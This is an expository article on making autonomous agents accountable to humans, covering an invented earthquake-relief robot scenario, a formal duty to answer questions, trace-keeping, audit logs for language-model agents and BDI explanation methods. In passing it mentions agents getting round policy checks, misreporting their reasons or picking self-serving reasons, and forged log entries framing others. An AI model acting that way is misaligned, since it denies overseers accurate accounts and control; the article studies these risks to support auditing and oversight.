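# Accountability of autonomous agents to humans: explanation, adaptation and human values

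## What does it mean for an artificial agent to be accountable?

Accountability is a relationship between two parties in which one must explain and justify its conduct to the other, and the other may question the explanation, judge it and act on the judgment. A minister is accountable to a parliament in this sense, and a contractor to a client. Researchers in multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how independent programs and robots work together, have begun to ask what a machine would need to be accountable in the same way.

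Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what an artificial agent would have to do to take part in an accountability process, whereas much of the debate about accountability and AI concerns the organisations that build and deploy such systems. They use "artificial agent" to mean a program or robot that pursues goals and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. It is still disputed whether such a machine can itself be accountable, or only the people behind it. But someone has to explain why the machine acted as it did, and often the only record of the reasons is in the machine.

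The account-giver (or "accountor") is the party that must explain, and the account-taker (or "accountee") is the party with the right to ask and judge. The account-taker is often the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, but it need not be. For example, a food company acts for its owners, but a regulator can require it to hand over the records that track its products.

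An accountability relationship always covers a limited domain. The regulator may ask the company where a batch of meat came from, but not about its pension scheme. According to the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, whose analysis Cranefield and Oren summarise, the account-taker has handed over some power to decide, and the domain is limited to the decisions that power covers. In return, the account-taker keeps the right to demand justification and to impose a sanction if the justification fails. The sanction can include taking the power back.

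### Many definitions, one core

Day and Klein's history of public accountability traces the idea to two old sources. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An official who lost could face a jury, and then exile or death. On estates, stewards kept accounts, which auditors checked against clear standards. "An account" has therefore long meant both a ledger and a speech in one's own defence. An artificial agent that hands over its complete log has provided the ledger, but it has not yet argued that it acted well.

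Modern usage is much broader. In a 2021 review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, Kaba counted 113 distinct conceptions of the term, and the number was rising sharply. One cause is that scholars in many fields took up the word at once. In their introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability* (2014), Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin list six of these fields, from international relations to social psychology. Lindberg's *Mapping accountability* (2013) adds that recent writers in public administration and development have partly lost touch with centuries of work in accounting and political science.

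Careless use of the word "accountability" explains some of the remaining confusion about what it means. In *The Public Accountability Review*, Schillemans (2013) read 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines and found that only 53% formally defined it. Some authors defined it and then seemed to forget the definition. Others used the word for things as different as annual reports, inspectorates and scandals.

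Yet about three quarters of the papers that did define accountability stayed within what Schillemans calls a minimal consensus. Accountability in this sense means giving answers to those with a legitimate claim on one's work. It arises when one party performs tasks for another, concerns past conduct, and proceeds in phases. This result is compatible with Kaba's, because Kaba counted the versions within one area of practice, while Schillemans checked whether versions from several disciplines share a common core. Anyone building an accountable agent needs that core first.

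### The three phases and the four remedies

The accountability process starts when an agent falls short of an acceptable standard, which may be well below the best possible result. Cranefield and Oren use the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a journey will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger has no complaint, even if a perfect run would have taken 20. But if the taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late and the passenger misses an expensive flight, the passenger has reason to ask why.

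Schillemans divides what follows into three phases:

1. In the information phase the account-giver reports on its conduct. The driver describes the route and the traffic.
2. In the debating phase the account-taker examines the report and asks for more, and the account-giver answers and defends itself. Why not the ring road? Had the driver heard about the accident?
3. In the judgment phase the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to use any sanction it has. The passenger accepts the explanation, or wants the fare back.

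An accountability dialogue is the whole exchange before judgment, in which one side requests an account and then questions and disputes it. A form with fixed fields could cover the request, but the questioning and dispute are harder to handle this way because neither side knows at the outset which facts will matter.

A party that expects to be questioned also behaves differently beforehand. It may choose a plan because it can defend it later, and keep records it would otherwise throw away. Cranefield and Oren include both among the things an accountable agent must work out for itself.

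A sanction is only one way an accountability process can end. Gibbons (2015), in *Accountability for Children's Rights*, a UNICEF working paper on what governments owe to children, argues that the process works only if failure has consequences, in the form of remedies or sanctions. Cranefield and Oren take four remedies from her work. Redress, the most common, gives the injured party what it should have had, by correcting the error or in some other way. Compensation is money for the harm. A sanction penalises whoever was at fault. A guarantee of non-repetition changes the rules, training, planning or monitoring that let the failure happen, and includes full public disclosure of the truth.

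Some remedies suit machines better than others. A delivery robot can redeliver a parcel or adopt a new rule. But it normally has no money to compensate anyone, and a penalty will affect its choices only if its designers have built it to avoid penalties. Remedies can also make sense when nobody was at fault. If a contractor followed every safety regulation and an accident happened anyway, a tribunal may clear the contractor and still recommend a new precaution.

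### Responsibility, answerability, transparency and liability

Several neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and authors draw the lines between them in different places. The following usage keeps them apart.

Responsibility has two senses. Forward-looking responsibility means being assigned a task, as a night nurse is assigned a ward. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what happened and who brought it about. Neither is enough for accountability. The public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick gives the example of a bus passenger who leaves an empty seat between two strangers, who then meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage but owes nobody an account of it.

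Answerability is the duty to answer a particular party's questions about past conduct, as long as the questions fall within an agreed scope. For example, a company director must answer shareholders' questions about the accounts at the annual meeting, but doesn't have to answer the same questions from a passer-by.

Transparency means that information is available. A town council that posts every invoice online is transparent even if no official will discuss them.

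Liability means facing consequences for a breach. A motorist who overstays a parking meter owes the fine, and the attendant does not need an explanation.

Jonathan Fox's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) shows how three of these fit together. Fox finds that, contrary to common belief, transparency does not reliably produce accountability, because exposure works through shame and some people are shameless. He separates the power to see information, the power to demand answers, and the power to sanction or compensate. With the first alone, transparency is "opaque", because outsiders see only what is already on file. When someone can also demand answers, new information about the institution's behaviour comes out, and accountability is soft. Accountability becomes hard only when the answers can also lead to sanctions or compensation.

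The scheme is useful for checking large claims about the accountability of machines. A company that publishes its agent's logs offers opaque transparency. If the agent also answers questions about the logs, its users have soft accountability. They have hard accountability only if someone who finds the answers inadequate can make the agent or its owner do something about it.

### What accountability is for

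Richard Mulgan, another scholar of public administration, sees accountability mainly as a means of control. In his view, superiors call subordinates to account, and penalise them if necessary, to make them do what the superiors want. A software agent that expects to be questioned after a failure, and perhaps sanctioned, has an incentive to put more resources into the goals it must answer for. The agent also benefits from the process because it can point to circumstances outside its control.

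Mark Bovens found three purposes of accountability recurring in the literature on government: democratic control, preventing concentrations of power, and learning. Cranefield and Oren consider the second probably less relevant to software than to human society. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2018) had earlier set it aside, explicitly assuming that its agents do not seek power. That assumption is about how people build agents, and where it fails, the second purpose becomes relevant again.

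Cranefield and his co-authors care most about learning as a purpose of accountability. As Bovens describes it, the prospect of sanctions pushes officials to look for better ways of working, and because the process is public, others in similar posts find out what people expect of them. An accountability dialogue between software agents could end with one sending the other a better plan. Schillemans and his colleagues had once named learning as one of three important debates in the accountability literature, but his count turned up only a handful of papers about it, several by the same group. He still thinks learning is a valid aim, but it has been studied less than its frequent mention suggests.

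The third common claim is that accountability builds trust. According to this argument, impersonal, rule-based controls let citizens rely on an agency they would otherwise suspect, and the resulting better performance earns further trust. There is a good deal of evidence on whether accountability changes people's behaviour. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. These findings do not automatically apply to software, which has no concern for its reputation unless someone programs in a substitute.

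Accountability also has drawbacks. March and Olsen observed that people who expect to answer for their decisions grow more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute this to human psychology and argue that it should not occur in rational agents designed to reason about accountability. But the effect does not seem to depend on human psychology. If unusual failures are sanctioned more heavily than ordinary ones, an agent that weighs possible sanctions will sometimes choose a mediocre plan that everyone recognises as standard practice over a better plan that it would struggle to defend.

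### Norms and BDI agents

In research on multiagent systems, a norm is an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to an agent under stated conditions, such as "do not enter a building while a rescue team is inside". A normative multiagent system is a system of several agents in which norms regulate the agents' conduct and the agents can represent, follow or break those norms.

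A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program whose beliefs are what it takes to be true, whose desires are its goals, and whose intentions are the plans it has committed to. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each suited to some goal in some circumstances. When a goal comes up, the agent looks for plans whose conditions match its beliefs, commits to one and carries it out. If the plan fails, the agent may try another. This design suits accountability because the program stores the reasons for an action separately. A person can ask which belief ruled out a plan, then correct the belief or rewrite the plan.

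### The earthquake-relief scenario

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake to which several countries have sent robots. Some drones map the ground and identify safe areas, and one large drone, A1, can carry deliveries. Separate groups of ground robots deliver supplies, clear debris and rescue casualties. A human operator sets priorities and norms for all the robots and drones, overrides their decisions in critical situations and holds them to account when something goes wrong.

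Supply robot S1 has to deliver to a zone where rescue robot C3 is collecting casualties. The routes are narrow and S1 is blocking C3. Rescue matters more, so S1 agrees to take another route, which adds an hour. On the new route it meets a hazard that isn't on any map. A debris robot has to stop its own work to clear the way, several more hours pass, and the wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse.

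The operator notices that S1 was late and asks for an account. S1 begins with its path plan. When the operator asks why it did not take a more direct route, S1 says that C3 was in the way. C3 tells the operator that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue, and the operator accepts this. The operator then asks why S1 was so late, and S1 says that it ran into the unmapped obstacle. S1 could have requested a special mapping flight, so the operator asks why it didn't. S1 cites a norm that a robot should request such a flight only if its mission has a priority above 5 and its map is at least a day old. The mission met the first condition, but the map was only two hours old.

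No robot has broken a rule, and the operator doesn't penalise any of them. Instead, the operator has A1 fly the supplies to the wounded as redress. The operator also requires all robots to change the norm so that a map counts as stale after one hour in an earthquake. Under the new version, S1 could have asked for its flight. Finally, the operator requires the mapping drones to fly more often for the next week and to postpone their maintenance checks to make time.

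The next day the temperature drops sharply, and a mapping drone's battery drains in mid-flight, causing it to crash. The operator's own supervisor opens an inquiry, with both the operator and the drone as account-givers. The inquiry reveals that the drone's battery check before each mission ignores temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The first inquiry concerned maps and routes, so it would not have revealed this fault. The operator sends every drone a formula for how its battery discharges at different temperatures and requires them to use it.

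A few days later several mapping drones stop working. The supervisor inquires again and traces the failures to the postponed maintenance. The remedy from the first inquiry has caused the damage, and the operator who ordered it has to answer for not asking a maintenance technician what the delay would do. A new norm requires that consultation before anyone reduces maintenance. The supervisor weighs the benefit of these last two changes against the extra work they create, although Cranefield and Oren concede that arguably only the drones from warmer countries needed the new battery check.

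The scenario is invented, including every answer S1 gives. S1 never gives a false reason or overwhelms the operator with log entries, but whether real agents can do the same is an open question. The story does show how much the outcome depends on the account-taker. S1 would not have mentioned mapping flights if the operator had not thought to ask, and a human made the worst decision in the sequence, intending it in good faith as a remedy.

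### What such an agent would need

Cranefield and colleagues drew up their requirements in 2018, with BDI agents and similar planning programs in mind. They proposed four properties that any accountable agent should have, and a fifth for agents whose actions affect people:

- *Expectation-aware*: the agent recognises when others have expectations of it, including the expectation that it will answer questions, and takes these into account when it chooses what to do.
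- *Answerable*: it can answer questions about its past decisions within an agreed scope, which means keeping enough information about its reasoning to do so some time later.
- *Argumentative*: it can sustain an extended dialogue in which the other side challenges its beliefs, plans, norms and values, and it can justify them or face further questions.
- *Meta-cognitive*: it can change its own reasoning as a result of such a dialogue, for example by replacing a plan, a norm or its method of choosing between plans.
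- *Value-aware*: it keeps information about how much the people or organisations it serves care about different human values, such as safety or privacy, and uses this in its decisions.

S1 shows most of these properties. It took account of a norm when planning its route, it could explain hours later why it had not requested a flight, and it then accepted a new threshold. But its answers were short and nobody contested them, so the scenario barely tests the third property. The properties also depend on one another. An agent that could explain its mistakes but not change its behaviour would keep repeating them. If an agent could change but had no ability to argue, it would accept any correction, including an order to skip maintenance.

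The 2018 paper also gave a first formal definition of answerability, as an obligation to reply to questions within the scope by a deadline. Cranefield and Oren's 2026 paper omits that analysis and the list of properties. It instead sets out twelve research challenges that follow the process from planning a task to choosing a remedy.

The larger change is in the machine's role. In 2018 the agent was questioned and its principal judged it, but in 2026 an agent may also be the account-taker. It would then have to notice that another agent's performance fell short, decide whether an inquiry is worth the time and effort, question the other agent, reach a judgment and choose a remedy. Very little of this can be done by looking up a rule. For example, a city council may maintain its storm drains to cope with a once-in-20-years downpour. After a once-in-100-years flood, it can defend itself by showing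 that this is best practice elsewhere. A software account-taker would need some model of best practice to tell that defence from an excuse, and Cranefield and Oren leave open whether a set of norms would be enough to provide one.

Human organisations tend to remedy each failure by adding another layer of procedure for everyone. Cranefield and Oren give the example of universities that require staff to submit more and more documentation for approval. They expect software account-takers to risk doing the same, and they identify targeting remedies at the agents that need them as a research problem.

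The 2018 list included human values, as a separate requirement, and an agent's ability to revise its own reasoning. Neither has a heading among the twelve challenges, and both appear mainly as results that accountability should bring about. Cranefield and Oren have not built an agent that meets the challenges. They propose a simulated testbed, perhaps of the earthquake, in which researchers could first test single skills, such as judging whether an account soundly explains what an agent did, and then run the whole process under increasingly difficult conditions.

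## What must an agent record, and what counts as an answer?

In the earthquake scenario, robot S1 could explain hours later why it had not asked for a mapping flight, because it had recorded the age of its map and the norm it applied. If it had recorded only its route, the operator would not have learned about the norm and could not have changed it. An agent therefore has to choose what to record before anyone questions it. Cranefield and colleagues start by defining what the agent owes the person asking, since that determines what it needs to record.

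### The duty to reply

They treat answerability as a conditional obligation, a norm that comes into force when the account-taker asks a question. The notation comes from an existing logic for obligations with deadlines:

```
answerable(ag, at, QL, S, δt, rt)  ≡
   for every q:   PREV(ask(at, ag, q))  and  in_scope(q, QL, S)
                  →  O( valid_reply(ag, at, q, S, δt) < now + rt )
```

The six terms in the first line describe one particular relationship:

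- *ag* is the account-giver and *at* is the account-taker.
- *QL* is the query language, the form in which the account-taker must put its questions.
- *S* is the scope. It might cover only certain types of goal, or only what the agent did in a certain role.
- *δt* is how far back the questions may reach. The agent can delete anything older, unless δt is infinite.
- *rt* is the longest the agent may take to reply.

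PREV(a) means that action a has just happened, so the first condition holds when the account-taker has just asked question q. The second holds if q is in the query language and within the scope. O(a < t) is the obligation to do a before time t, and "now" is the moment when both conditions became true. So whenever the account-taker asks an in-scope question, the account-giver must send a valid reply within time rt, based on the last δt of its trace.

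The trace is the record of what the agent perceived, believed, considered, chose and did. It has to include the options the agent rejected and the plans that failed, as well as what worked.

The obligation doesn't depend on any one meaning of "valid reply", as long as both parties share one. Cranefield and colleagues offer a candidate. They treat the trace as a set of facts, and a question as a statement with a gap in it. "Which route did you take?" becomes "S1 took route X", and an answer fills in X. They write σ for a way of filling the gaps and σ(q) for the completed statement. The symbol ⊨ means "entails": some facts entail a statement if it must be true whenever they are. The symbol ⊥ means that the agent found no answer. With τ|q,S standing for the part of the trace that is recent enough, within scope and relevant to the question, there are two kinds of valid reply:

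```
1.  If no σ gives  τ|q,S ⊨ σ(q),
    then ⊥ is a valid reply.

2.  If  τ|q,S ⊨ σ(q),
    and τ|q,S divides into two separate parts, reasons and rest,
    and rest alone does not entail σ(q),
    then ⟨σ, reasons⟩ is a valid reply.
```

Under the first clause, an agent may reply that it has no answer only if its trace contains none. Under the second, the answer must be correct and come with reasons it depends on, meaning that the answer no longer follows without them.

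### The two-hour-old map

Suppose S1 must answer for decisions made in the past 24 hours (δt) and reply within ten minutes (rt). If it decided against the mapping flight at 10:00 and the operator asks about it at 16:00, the decision is six hours old, so S1 must answer by 16:10.

"Why did you not request a new map?" is not yet a statement with a gap. Someone has to recast it, perhaps as "at 10:00, condition X of the mapping norm was not met". The relevant trace might then contain four facts:

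- F1: A robot should request a mapping flight only if its mission has a priority above 5 and its map is at least 24 hours old.
- F2: The mission's priority was 7. (Any figure above 5 fits the scenario.)
- F3: The map was 2 hours old.
- F4: S1 considered requesting a flight and rejected the option.

The first condition was met, since 7 is more than 5, but the second was not, since 2 is less than 24. S1 therefore fills in X as "the map is at least 24 hours old" and gives F1 and F3 as its reasons. The reply is valid because F2 and F4 alone do not entail that answer.

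Both conditions would have been met under the one-hour threshold that the operator introduced afterwards, so no value of X would make the statement true and S1 would have to reply ⊥. But ⊥ would also be the valid reply under the old threshold if δt were only four hours, because the decision would be older than that. An operator who receives ⊥ cannot tell whether every condition was met or the record doesn't go back far enough.

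### Replies that pass the test and shouldn't

S1 could also give all four facts as its reasons. This reply is valid too, because no facts would be left over, and an empty set of facts entails nothing about maps. The same is true of a trace with four million facts, so an agent can meet its obligation by giving its complete log, even if the reason is hard to find in it.

The reasons don't have to establish the answer either. Suppose S1 sends only F3, that the map was two hours old. The remaining facts include the norm but not the map's age, so the answer doesn't follow from them and the reply meets the definition. But an operator who doesn't know the threshold can't check from this reply that a condition failed. Where there are several correct answers, giving one is also enough under the definition. If S1 rejected three routes and the operator asks which, S1 can name just one.

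In other cases the test is too strict. Suppose a second norm forbade flights in high wind, the wind was high, and the operator asked only whether the rules excluded a flight. S1 answers yes and gives F1 and F3, which fully establish the answer. The reply still fails, because the remaining facts include the wind and the second norm, which also exclude the flight. To pass, S1 must include at least one fact from each independent ground. This is partly useful, because it prevents an agent from giving its most respectable reason and omitting another.

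Logic alone does not determine which reasons an agent should give. Requiring reasons that entail the answer and contain nothing superfluous would exclude both the complete log and the bare F3, but the agent could still choose whichever sufficient reasons suited it.

Cranefield and colleagues say that their definition leaves the choice of reasons partly open, that the right choice depends on the domain and context, and that the two agents will generally need a series of questions to build a shared picture. For example, an operator who receives only F3 can ask how old the map would have had to be. In 2026, Cranefield and Oren accept that an agent could send its whole trace, perhaps with its planning method, and leave the analysis to the account-taker, but they think a human is very unlikely to have the time or ability to do it. They would rather the agent pick a more abstract version, which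 the two sides then refine in the debating phase. How the agent should pick that version is an open research question.

### Storing less than the whole trace

A robot that kept every sensor reading and every belief would soon run out of storage. The limit δt controls how long it must keep its records, and what Cranefield and colleagues call a projection function controls how much it must keep. The function turns each full state of the agent into a smaller record, possibly losing information on the way. For a given scope S, the designer needs a function f_S with this property:

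```
for every in-scope question q, every possible trace τ and every σ:

    τ|q,S ⊨ σ(q)    if and only if    f_S(τ)|q ⊨ σ(q)
```

The reduced record must give exactly the same answers as the full one, so leaving out details must neither remove answers nor add new ones.

If the scope covers only how S1 applied its norms, S1 can discard its camera images and wheel speeds. For each decision, it might keep the norm, the values it tested and the result. It could even store only "map-age condition: failed", which is enough to identify the condition that was not met. But if the operator may also ask how old the map was, S1 has to keep the map's age as well.

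The property has to hold for every possible trace, including runs that nobody has foreseen, and the designer must know the scope beforehand. If the scope is widened during a later inquiry, the discarded facts cannot be recovered. The property also doesn't protect the reasons for an answer. For example, the entry "map-age condition: failed" preserves the answer but drops the facts that would justify it. Cranefield and colleagues leave open how to choose the function. They also leave open the converse problem of which questions an agent can answer from the kind of audit trail it already keeps, which is the more practical problem for systems already in use.

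### Relevance, detail and privacy

The definition of a valid reply assumes there is a way to tell which facts are relevant to a question. Cranefield and colleagues were not sure in 2018 that one exists, and without it the agent has to search everything. By 2026, Cranefield and Oren had specified that a trace should hold the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options considered and taken, with justifications, and the observed results. They leave out general resources such as the plan library, although an agent may cite a particular plan from it.

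The two sides may still disagree about what is relevant, and it may be unclear how much detail to record. Events outside the agent's control can also change what matters. For example, if robot C3 finished its rescue and cleared the direct route while S1 was still on its detour, investigators might want to know when the route was cleared. S1 could tell them only if it had kept monitoring a road it wasn't using. Privacy is also a problem when an agent works on several tasks at once, because a record kept for one client may reveal another's business.

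Cranefield and Oren suspect there may be no provably correct choice of requirements, and suggest that the organisation could set them as norms. A good reason not to let the account-giver set them is that it could then avoid keeping records that might count against it.

### What language-model agents usually log

All of this assumes an agent that stores its beliefs and norms as separate pieces of data. In many current agents, a language model (a neural network that generates text) reads a long prompt and decides which tool to call next, such as a web search, a database query or an email program. The model has no separate entry for a belief or a rejected option. An engineer can easily log its input text, its output text and its tool calls.

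An auditor can use a good log of tool calls to find out which file the agent deleted, what the database returned and where an email went. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends also linking each output to the later steps that used it. An auditor could then follow a wrong figure from a search result to a payment.

Existing agent logs often lack the information needed to check whether an agent followed the rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran existing logs through an automatic rule-checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the checker could only flag risky kinds of action.

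The tool log also omits what was in the model's prompt when it acted. On a long task, the surrounding software, which Shah and Kathrotia call the harness, replaces older parts of the prompt with a summary to save space. In one set of tests they cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. An agent told at the start not to contact a client may therefore email the client two hundred steps later. The log would show the email, but not that the instruction was no longer in the prompt.

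Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record each time information moves into or out of the prompt or the agent's memory. The record would include the information's source, what was kept and what authority the agent was acting under. They assign this to the harness because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Better logging of inputs does not show whether a model's stated reasons are true.

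### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must provide before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In their main example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. They set five conditions:

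- *Action recoverability*: an auditor can reconstruct every action that matters to a policy, including tool calls, file changes and approvals.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record shows the phases of the run. Perhaps the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and a person approved a rewritten version. With only the final email on file, an auditor can't tell a routine message from a successful attempt to get round the check.
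- *Policy checkability*: the record has enough in it to decide mechanically whether the agent complied with a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution*: an auditor can follow the chain from the program that acted back to whoever started the task, through any agents in between.
- *Evidence integrity*: nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The lowest of four levels has no protection. At the next, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Above that, each entry is tied to the one before by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. At the top, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record for themselves.

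Nian and colleagues define measurements for each condition. The two for action recoverability, coverage and fidelity, show how a long log can still lack the details needed to reconstruct an agent's actions. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls and the log records only the tool's name for each. If reconstructing a call takes five fields (name, arguments, output, caller and approval), the log scores 10/10 for coverage and 1/5 for fidelity.

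They also prove a simple proposition about policy checkability. If a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, nobody could tell whether S1 followed the mapping norm from a log that recorded its every movement but omitted the age of its map. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it implies that designers must list the questions before deciding what to store, as projection also requires.

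For the first of their three pieces of evidence, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Most of the problems involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses rather than missing records, so they bear on auditability only indirectly. The count may also be too high, because when the group ran a later version of the scanner on another platform, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms.

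A program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak excuse for not keeping records. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it did not capture the full chain of delegation.

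When logs are missing, statistical signals hidden in the text that each agent generates can help show which agent wrote what, though they can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Using these signals, the researchers could attribute 82 to 87% of the final text to the right agent. When they removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

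All three tools come from the same group, which has not yet fully audited any system. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection rules limiting how much personal data an organisation keeps, but they leave the conflict unresolved. As a partial solution, Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping the full text in a store with restricted access.

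Sometimes a decision people made before the agent ran explains what it did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside the technical events of training and deployment, so that these decisions are not left in someone's email.

### From a record to a finding of responsibility

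Even a complete and trustworthy record doesn't show whose action caused an outcome. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a protected record with a method for calculating this. It is meant for factories and warehouses where language models direct many machines and, after an accident, the machine vendor, the software provider and the operator all have reason to blame each other.

In their system, the sender signs every message between agents, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it is committing to. A recorder seals the messages in batches so that later changes show. After an accident, someone defines the bad outcome precisely, for instance that a person came closer to a moving robot than the safety limit allows. The software follows the citations back from there and proceeds in three steps:

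1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages that would have prevented the outcome had they been different, and grades each set. The grade is 1/(|X*| + |W*|), where |X*| is the number of messages in the set and |W*| is the number of other factors that the calculation has to hold fixed.
3. It reruns the incident without the supposed cause, to check that the risk really falls.

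If removing one command would have prevented the accident, its sender gets a grade of 1. If two commands were each enough to cause it, only removing both would have prevented it, and each sender gets 1/2. The grades measure how much difference each sender made, not shares of blame, so they need not add up to 1.

The final report follows the structure of negligence law. It covers what duty each party had, whether the party breached it, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. A party can therefore breach a duty without causing anything, or contribute to the harm without being culpable. S1 would not be culpable because, although its late arrival contributed to the harm, it broke no norm.

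Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. They measured error as the distance between the reported grades and the true ones. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589, and the best competing method had 0.223. Audita had 0.170 when it could see the correct answers and 0.159 when it could not. In at least 95% of the failures, responsibility was shared between a model that made a mistake and the one that was supposed to combine the answers properly, so any method that named a single culprit missed the other.

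They also built a benchmark of simulated robot accidents, with structures based on 42 public accident reports. Audita made no errors on any of the benchmark's main structures. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, whereas the language-model judges always named someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The benchmark defines true responsibility with the same theory of causation that Audita computes, so the perfect scores show that the calculation works, but not that the theory matches what a court or an injured worker would think fair.

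The tampering test does not have this weakness. Forged entries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy of the record, but the same forgeries changed nothing on the signed record.

The method can verify a cause exactly only if the whole system can be rerun exactly, which is not usually possible with a commercial model on someone else's servers. On 184 ordinary logs that could not be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language-model judges, which scored between 41 and 51%. The method cannot detect coordination outside the recorded channel. Its findings also depend on which duties someone has registered. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases.

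### Actions the agent did not take

The operator's most useful question to S1 was about something S1 had not done, and a log of tool calls has no entry for a call the agent never made. Audita can represent an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, but only where a registered duty required the action. S1 had no duty to request a flight, so Audita would have correctly cleared it, and the operator might never have learned that the threshold was too long.

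The five conditions in *Auditable Agents* leave the same gap. They cover what happened, in what context, whether it was allowed, who did it and whether the evidence is sound. An agent could satisfy all five without recording the alternatives it weighed, which the 2018 definition of a trace explicitly includes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log how an agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected, along with its tool calls and their results. Under *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), an agent may make no lasting change until it has recorded what it claimed, the evidence, what it tested, what was still missing and the verdict. *TRACE* is so far a design without performance results. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a supervising program that approves or declines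 what other agents propose and records which rule each declined proposal would have broken.

That last record is reliable because ordinary code writes it when it applies the rule, much as a BDI agent would. But it covers only proposals an agent put forward. If a language model drops an idea before proposing it, the only evidence is whatever the model writes about its own thinking.

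## How can an agent explain its conduct to the person it answers to?

When an operator asks why a delivery was late, a program has to turn the agent's trace into an answer. One family of methods for BDI agents began as a way to help programmers understand puzzling behavior, which in their case is usually caused by a bug.

Ko and Myers built a debugging tool, the Whyline, that lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask, for example, why it is red, or why some event did not happen. The tool records the program's run and traces back from the click to the relevant code. People using it fixed bugs in half the time it took others with a traditional debugger, according to *An Inquisitive Code Editor for Addressing Novice Programmers' Misconceptions of Program Behavior* (2021), although novices may still not understand the code it shows them. In *Debugging agent programs with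 "why?" Questions*, Winikoff (2017) adapted the idea to AgentSpeak, a language for writing BDI agents, and formally defined the "why?" and "why not?" questions a person can ask and their answers. In a BDI program, the answer can be a belief or a goal instead of a line of code, so people who don't program can also understand it.

### Computing an answer to "why?"

People explain their own actions by citing what they wanted, what they believed, and what they liked or disliked about the options. The psychologist Bertram Malle calls these reasons desires, beliefs and valuings. In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues built a method for answering "why did you do X?" in the same terms.

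Their example is Jo, an academic who wants coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen machine is free, but it makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. Ann has a good machine in her office, which Jo can use if Ann is there. A shop a few buildings away sells the best coffee, if Jo has money. The method represents these choices as a goal tree. "Get coffee" branches into the three options, each with its condition, and each option branches into actions such as walking to the shop and paying.

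Suppose Jo goes to the shop when Ann is out and a staff card is available. The software works through the tree and the trace and collects:

- the conditions that made the choice possible (Jo had money);
- the conditions whose failure ruled out other options (Ann was not in her office);
- a valuing for each option that Jo could have taken but didn't (Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's).

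The explanation can also include the goal, any later step the action prepared for (Jo paid in order to get the coffee) and any option Jo tried without success. If the action isn't in the trace, the software rejects the question.

The 2018 definition of a valid reply let an agent choose among sufficient reasons. This method removes that choice because the tree and the trace determine the whole list, though the list can get long.

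### "Why this instead of that?"

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the alternative to shorten the answer. On another day, Jo fetches a staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Jo could have borrowed a colleague's card and had money for the shop, but Ann was out. The question is why Jo fetched Jo's own card. With D for a desire, B for a belief and V for a valuing (the less preferred option comes first), the two versions of the answer are:

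```
Full:         D: getKitchenCoffee
              B: ownCard
              B: staffCardAvailable
              B: not AnnInOffice
              V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard
              V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee

Contrastive   B: ownCard
(instead of   V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard
borrowing):
```

To get the shorter version, the software finds the point in the tree where fetching one's own card and borrowing one diverge. It discards the goals and conditions above that point, since they would explain borrowing a card equally well, and keeps what bears on the choice between the two. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the software computes an answer for each action the agent could have taken instead and merges the answers.

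Winikoff compared the two versions on 1,000 randomly generated trees of at least 20 nodes. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten factors.

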